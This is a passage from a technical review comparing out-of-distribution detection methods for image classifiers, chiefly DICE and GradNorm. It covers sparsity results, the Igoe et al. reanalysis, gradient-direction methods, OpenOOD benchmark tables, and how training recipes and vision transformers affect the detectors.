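Sun and Li also measured the gap between the mean outputs for ID and OOD images. It was 6.67 with all the weights and 7.92 at a sparsity of 0.9, an increase of 19%, so the weights that DICE removed had been narrowing the gap. Rescaling the whole layer could widen the gap as much without improving detection, but the wider gap and the improved FPR95 together indicate that DICE does more than reduce noise around fixed averages.

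Further evidence comes from varying the sparsity. Sun and Li report these results, in per cent:

| Sparsity | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.55 | 58.41 | 75.20 |
| 0.1 | 21.92 | 40.25 | 73.38 |
| 0.3 | 21.75 | 34.70 | 73.57 |
| 0.5 | 21.76 | 34.58 | 73.80 |
| 0.7 | 21.76 | 34.75 | 73.82 |
| 0.9 | 21.76 | 40.10 | 73.36 |
| 0.99 | 57.57 | 75.79 | 63.28 |

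Most of DICE's benefit comes from removing the first 10% of the weights. On ImageNet, this lowers the FPR95 by 18.16 points, about three quarters of the improvement at a sparsity of 0.7. On CIFAR-10, it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Trained last layers usually have far more than 10% of their weights below zero, so the weights that DICE removes first are probably all negative, and removing them can't lower any logit or OOD score. If so, the early improvement must come from raising the scores of ID images, especially the low-scoring ones that set the threshold, by more than those of many OOD images.

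Raising DICE's sparsity from 0.3 to 0.7 removes about 820,000 more weights but changes the FPR95 on ImageNet by less than 0.2 points, so those weights barely affect detection. This fits poorly with the idea that DICE works by removing many unimportant weights that each add a little noise. The results fit better with a smaller set of harmful weights, many of them negative, but lower variance may also contribute, since dropping large negative weights reduces variance too.

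DICE is easy to tune because its performance changes little between the extremes of sparsity, so the tuning images only have to rule out those extremes. Sun and Li chose the sparsity using random-noise images, which look nothing like the OOD photographs in the tests, but their choice for ImageNet, 0.7, was only 0.17 points worse than the best value, 0.5.

At a sparsity of 0.7, labeling images with the sparsified weights would lower ImageNet accuracy from 75.20% to 73.82%. DICE avoids this drop by labeling them with the original weights, which requires one extra calculation at the last layer.

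### Why the papers' results cannot be compared directly

On ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 34.75% for DICE and 54.70% for GradNorm, but the two papers used different networks and image sizes. The energy score, which has the same formula and was tested on the same OOD sets in both papers, had an FPR95 of 58.41% in the DICE paper and 71.03% in the GradNorm paper. More than 12 points of the roughly 20-point gap between DICE and GradNorm were therefore already present in the baseline.

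A method's benefit also depends on the network, so subtracting the baseline doesn't solve the problem. GradNorm's gain over the energy score was 16.33 points on ResNetv2-101 and 10.29 on DenseNet-121. ReAct's gain was 26.98 points on ResNet-50 but 17.37 on MobileNet-v2, a smaller network that Sun and colleagues also tested. Even the ranking of the older detectors changes. The energy score did better than ODIN on ResNetv2-101 but worse on ResNet-50.

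The CIFAR results have the same problem, since the networks and the OOD sets differ. Sun and Li cite GradNorm but did not test it, so neither paper compares the two methods on the same network.

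## What later analyses and benchmarks found

Later work weakened the case for both methods. One analysis found that GradNorm's success does not depend on gradients, and GradNorm performed close to chance on CIFAR-10 in a large benchmark. On ImageNet, both methods beat the energy score on easy out-of-distribution images but did worse than it on hard ones.

### GradNorm without gradients

Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm works because it combines the size of the features with the predicted probabilities, and that the gradient is only an indirect way to compute both. They compared GradNorm with scores that need no gradients, including GradNorm's probability factor alone and its feature factor multiplied by the energy score. Their small tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10, with each dataset in turn as the ID data. Their large test used the ImageNet benchmark and a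 ResNetv2-101, as in the GradNorm paper. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| ID data | OOD data | Probability factor | GradNorm | Feature factor × energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 99.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8 | 99.5 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
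| **Small tests** | **Average** | **93.5** | **90.6** | **89.6** |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 88.5 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| ImageNet | SUN | 83.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet | Places | 78.9 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 76.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| **ImageNet** | **Average** | **81.6** | **86.4** | **87.9** |

In the small tests, multiplying the probability factor by the feature factor helped in only one of the six pairs. On ImageNet it helped on all four OOD sets, but multiplying the feature factor by the energy score worked even better, likely because the energy score, unlike the probability factor, has no ceiling.

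Igoe and colleagues then tried 48 combinations of feature norm and output score on ImageNet. The best multiplied the energy score by a feature norm with an exponent of 0.3 and reached an AUROC of 91.7%. They chose this combination using the test images, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. The 87.9% in the table is better evidence because it comes from a score with the same L1 feature norm as GradNorm.

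They also proposed their own gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient norm over labels drawn from the classifier's predicted probabilities. It averaged 92.5% in the small tests but only 69.4% on ImageNet. At the last layer, ExGrad is the feature factor times twice the sum of p_c(1 − p_c), which is small for confident predictions. On ID images, the feature factor therefore tends to raise the score while the sum tends to lower it. The same happens when GradNorm's target is the predicted class, and this probably explains ExGrad's poor ImageNet result.

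Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's idea that gradients are large when a network has to learn new features. A network can fit a single image to almost any label without learning anything general, so they added one training image from each class to the loss. If the idea were right, gradients from the whole network should detect OOD images better than those from the last layer. Instead, the AUROC was 78.7% for the whole network and 92.5% for the last layer. This counts against the idea, though summing over every layer may again hide a useful signal in a few of them.

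Huang and colleagues had published the factorisation themselves, so the two groups agree on what GradNorm computes. They disagree on whether its success shows that gradients are useful. The algebra supports Igoe and colleagues on this point, but it does not settle whether other uses of gradients could help.

### Using the direction of the gradient

Two later methods also use the gradient's direction, which could carry information that its size leaves out.

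Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, first find the main directions in which ID features vary, using a small random sample of training images (ten per class for ImageNet). For each new image, they compute the last-layer gradient and use the size of its component along those directions as the score. A low score indicates that the image is OOD. They report that GradOrth lowers FPR95 by 2.71% to 8.05% compared with strong earlier detectors.

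Like GradNorm, GradOrth doesn't need backpropagation. Each entry of the last-layer gradient is a feature multiplied by an error term for one class, and the projection changes only the features. The score is therefore the size of the projected features times the size of the error terms. Unlike GradNorm, GradOrth also uses the direction of the features, which the forward pass already provides. This could help with OOD images that have large features in unusual directions, because GradNorm counts those features in full while GradOrth removes most of them.

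*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of direction. It builds on the finding that, in a well-trained network, images of the same class produce similar gradients, so ID gradients lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. GradPCA estimates this subspace from the average gradient of each class. To score an image, it subtracts the overall mean gradient from the image's gradient, then computes the fraction of the resulting vector's length that falls inside the subspace. The score therefore depends on the direction of the centred gradient and not on its length.

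Seleznova and colleagues also prove that if all ID gradients lie exactly in a subspace, any input whose gradient has a component outside it must be OOD. But an OOD input's gradient can also lie inside the subspace, so GradPCA can miss some OOD inputs.

By default, GradPCA uses gradients from the last hidden layer, so the factorisation into final features and probabilities no longer applies. It had the highest average AUROC across six benchmarks of the detectors that Seleznova and colleagues compared, which is some evidence that gradients from earlier layers are useful. They did not compare it with GradNorm. On a pretrained ResNetV2-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, GradPCA had an average FPR95 of 27.87%, compared with 31.79% for GradOrth, but a similar method that uses activations instead of gradients did better, at 23.12%. Direction clearly carries useful information, but there is much weaker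 evidence for taking it from gradients rather than activations.

In the same experiments, DICE's performance depended heavily on the network. On the pretrained ResNetV2-50, its FPR95 was 28.30%, less than half the energy score's 58.41%. On a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-100, it was 71.28%, worse than the energy score's 65.95%. Seleznova and colleagues chose the two networks to have similar classification accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the reversal.

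### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, tests many detectors on the same networks and images. Li and Sun co-wrote it, so it is unlikely to be biased against their own methods. The benchmark tunes detectors on separate validation images, including real OOD photographs, whereas Sun and Li used random noise to choose DICE's sparsity.

For ImageNet, the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is drawn from Open Images. The near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its creators checked by hand. The table gives AUROC in per cent and includes ASH, a later method that reshapes the features before computing the energy score. The ImageNet-1K results are for a ResNet-50, and the others are for ResNet-18 networks.

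| Detector | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | CIFAR-10 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 88.03 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 82.50 | 90.86 | 87.58 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 72.75 | 84.26 | 54.90 |
| DICE | 73.07 | 90.95 | 81.78 | 90.80 | 78.34 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 81.87 | 92.31 | 87.11 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 75.27 |

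On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm improved on the energy score by 0.78 points for far-OOD images, and DICE by 1.48. For near-OOD images, both fell almost three points behind the energy score and did worse than even MSP. DICE's near-OOD result is unsurprising because these images are likely to activate many of the same features as ID images. ReAct and ASH improved on the energy score in both groups.

ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the ImageNet classes as ID data. MSP and the energy score detected far-OOD inputs better on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet-1K, but GradNorm did worse, with an AUROC six points lower. Both benchmarks use the same OOD images, so the difference must come from the classifier or its ID classes.

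DICE's large gain on CIFAR-100 in Sun and Li's tests also mostly disappeared. On OpenOOD's ResNet-18, DICE had an AUROC of 80.01% for far-OOD images, compared with 79.77% for the energy score. For near-OOD images, DICE had 79.38% and the energy score had 80.91%.

GradNorm did better in a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual images of the ImageNet classes to the ID data. A good detector should accept these images, but many flag them. GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC fell by about 10 points to 62.70%, while MSP's fell by about 15 points to 60.79%. On far-OOD images, GradNorm reached 83.49% and MSP 72.32%. GradNorm may suit systems that regularly receive poor-quality images of familiar objects, if the OOD images are easy to detect.

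### GradNorm's conflicting CIFAR-10 results

GradNorm had the best average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but its AUROC in OpenOOD is close to chance, at 54.90% for near-OOD and 57.55% for far-OOD images. MSP reaches 90.73% on the same far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over three training runs, and GradNorm's varied by only a few points between runs, so one bad run does not explain its low scores.

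The choice of test images explains some of the difference. OpenOOD includes two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small ImageNet pictures), and GradNorm's paper had none like them. But the far-OOD sets are very similar. Both tests use SVHN, Textures and Places365, and OpenOOD replaces the cropped LSUN images, on which GradNorm was almost perfect, with MNIST. Even if GradNorm had ranked every MNIST image above every CIFAR-10 image, its AUROC on the other three sets would average only about 77%.

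MNIST and SVHN are not always hard for GradNorm either. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a different network, Igoe and colleagues got AUROCs of 91.3% on MNIST and 99.5% on SVHN. This suggests that the classifier is the main cause. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, a small network whose standard version has 64 final features, whereas OpenOOD's ResNet-18 has 512. GradNorm also did worse on wider networks in Huang and colleagues' own ImageNet tests. Width is a plausible cause, but differences in training could have the same effect, and no experiment has separated the two.

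The feature factor probably causes the failure. With ten classes, the probability factor ranks images much as MSP does, and MSP works well on this network. For the product to perform near chance, OOD images must often have features at least as large as those of ID images. This is an inference from the formula, since OpenOOD does not test the two factors separately, but it agrees with the small tests by Igoe and colleagues, where the feature factor usually hurt performance.

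### Methods that followed DICE

DICE keeps the same weights for every image, but later methods make the choice depend more on the input. In *LINe*, Ahn, Park and Kim (2023) select important neurons separately for each class. They estimate each neuron's contribution with Shapley values, which divide credit among parts that act together, and then mask the neurons that contribute little to the predicted class. This avoids DICE's tendency to rank class-specific features low.

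ASH changes the activations instead of the weights. It removes the activations below a chosen percentile for each image and, in its best-known versions, enlarges the rest. Behpour and colleagues object that it has no principled way of deciding what to remove and may discard important information. Its OpenOOD results are mixed in a similar way to DICE's. ASH was the best of the six detectors in the table on ImageNet-1K but did worse than DICE on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images. SCALE, a successor to ASH, also reshapes the activations before computing the energy score.

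### Other training methods and vision transformers

Most of these tests use classifiers trained in a standard way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images. SCALE had the best average rank, and ASH was also among the leaders. DICE and GradNorm were among the weaker detectors.

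GradNorm and DICE both had their best or nearly best results on the original, conventionally trained ResNet-50. ReAct, ASH and SCALE show the same pattern, which Krumpl and colleagues take as a sign that detectors have become too specialised to standard training. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain DICE's weak results, since the researchers used validation images to choose its sparsity from five values between 10% and 90%. GradNorm has no settings to tune.

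Newer training methods can change the features these detectors rely on. In a study by Krumpl and colleagues, one recipe raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.19% to 80.92% but made the features much smaller and left many more of them close to zero. With that recipe, ReAct's FPR95 rose from 16.75% to 88.55%. The study does not give a similar breakdown for GradNorm or DICE, but GradNorm depends directly on feature size, and DICE uses average activations to choose its weights. Across the study, the match between detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of detector alone accounted for 7%. A ranking from one network is therefore a poor guide to which detector will work best on another.

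Zhang and colleagues found that ReAct and ASH performed much worse on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Krumpl and colleagues found the same for activation-shaping methods in general on four differently trained versions of ViT-B/16. DICE may also have trouble with transformers because their final features can be negative, so removing weights with negative average contributions can lower a logit as well as raise it. Transformers also usually normalise their final features, which leaves less variation in size for GradNorm to use.

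GradNorm is still competitive on transformers in some cases. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, including GradNorm but not DICE, on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. On the transformers, GradNorm was among the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best in one setting, which used far-OOD images with Tiny ImageNet as the ID data.

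GradNorm improved when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first removed the parts of an image's features that lay outside the main directions of its predicted class. This filtering gave better results in 25 of 32 comparisons on the transformers and put GradNorm in the leading group in four settings instead of one. Like GradOrth, the filtering makes the score depend on the direction of the features as well as their size.
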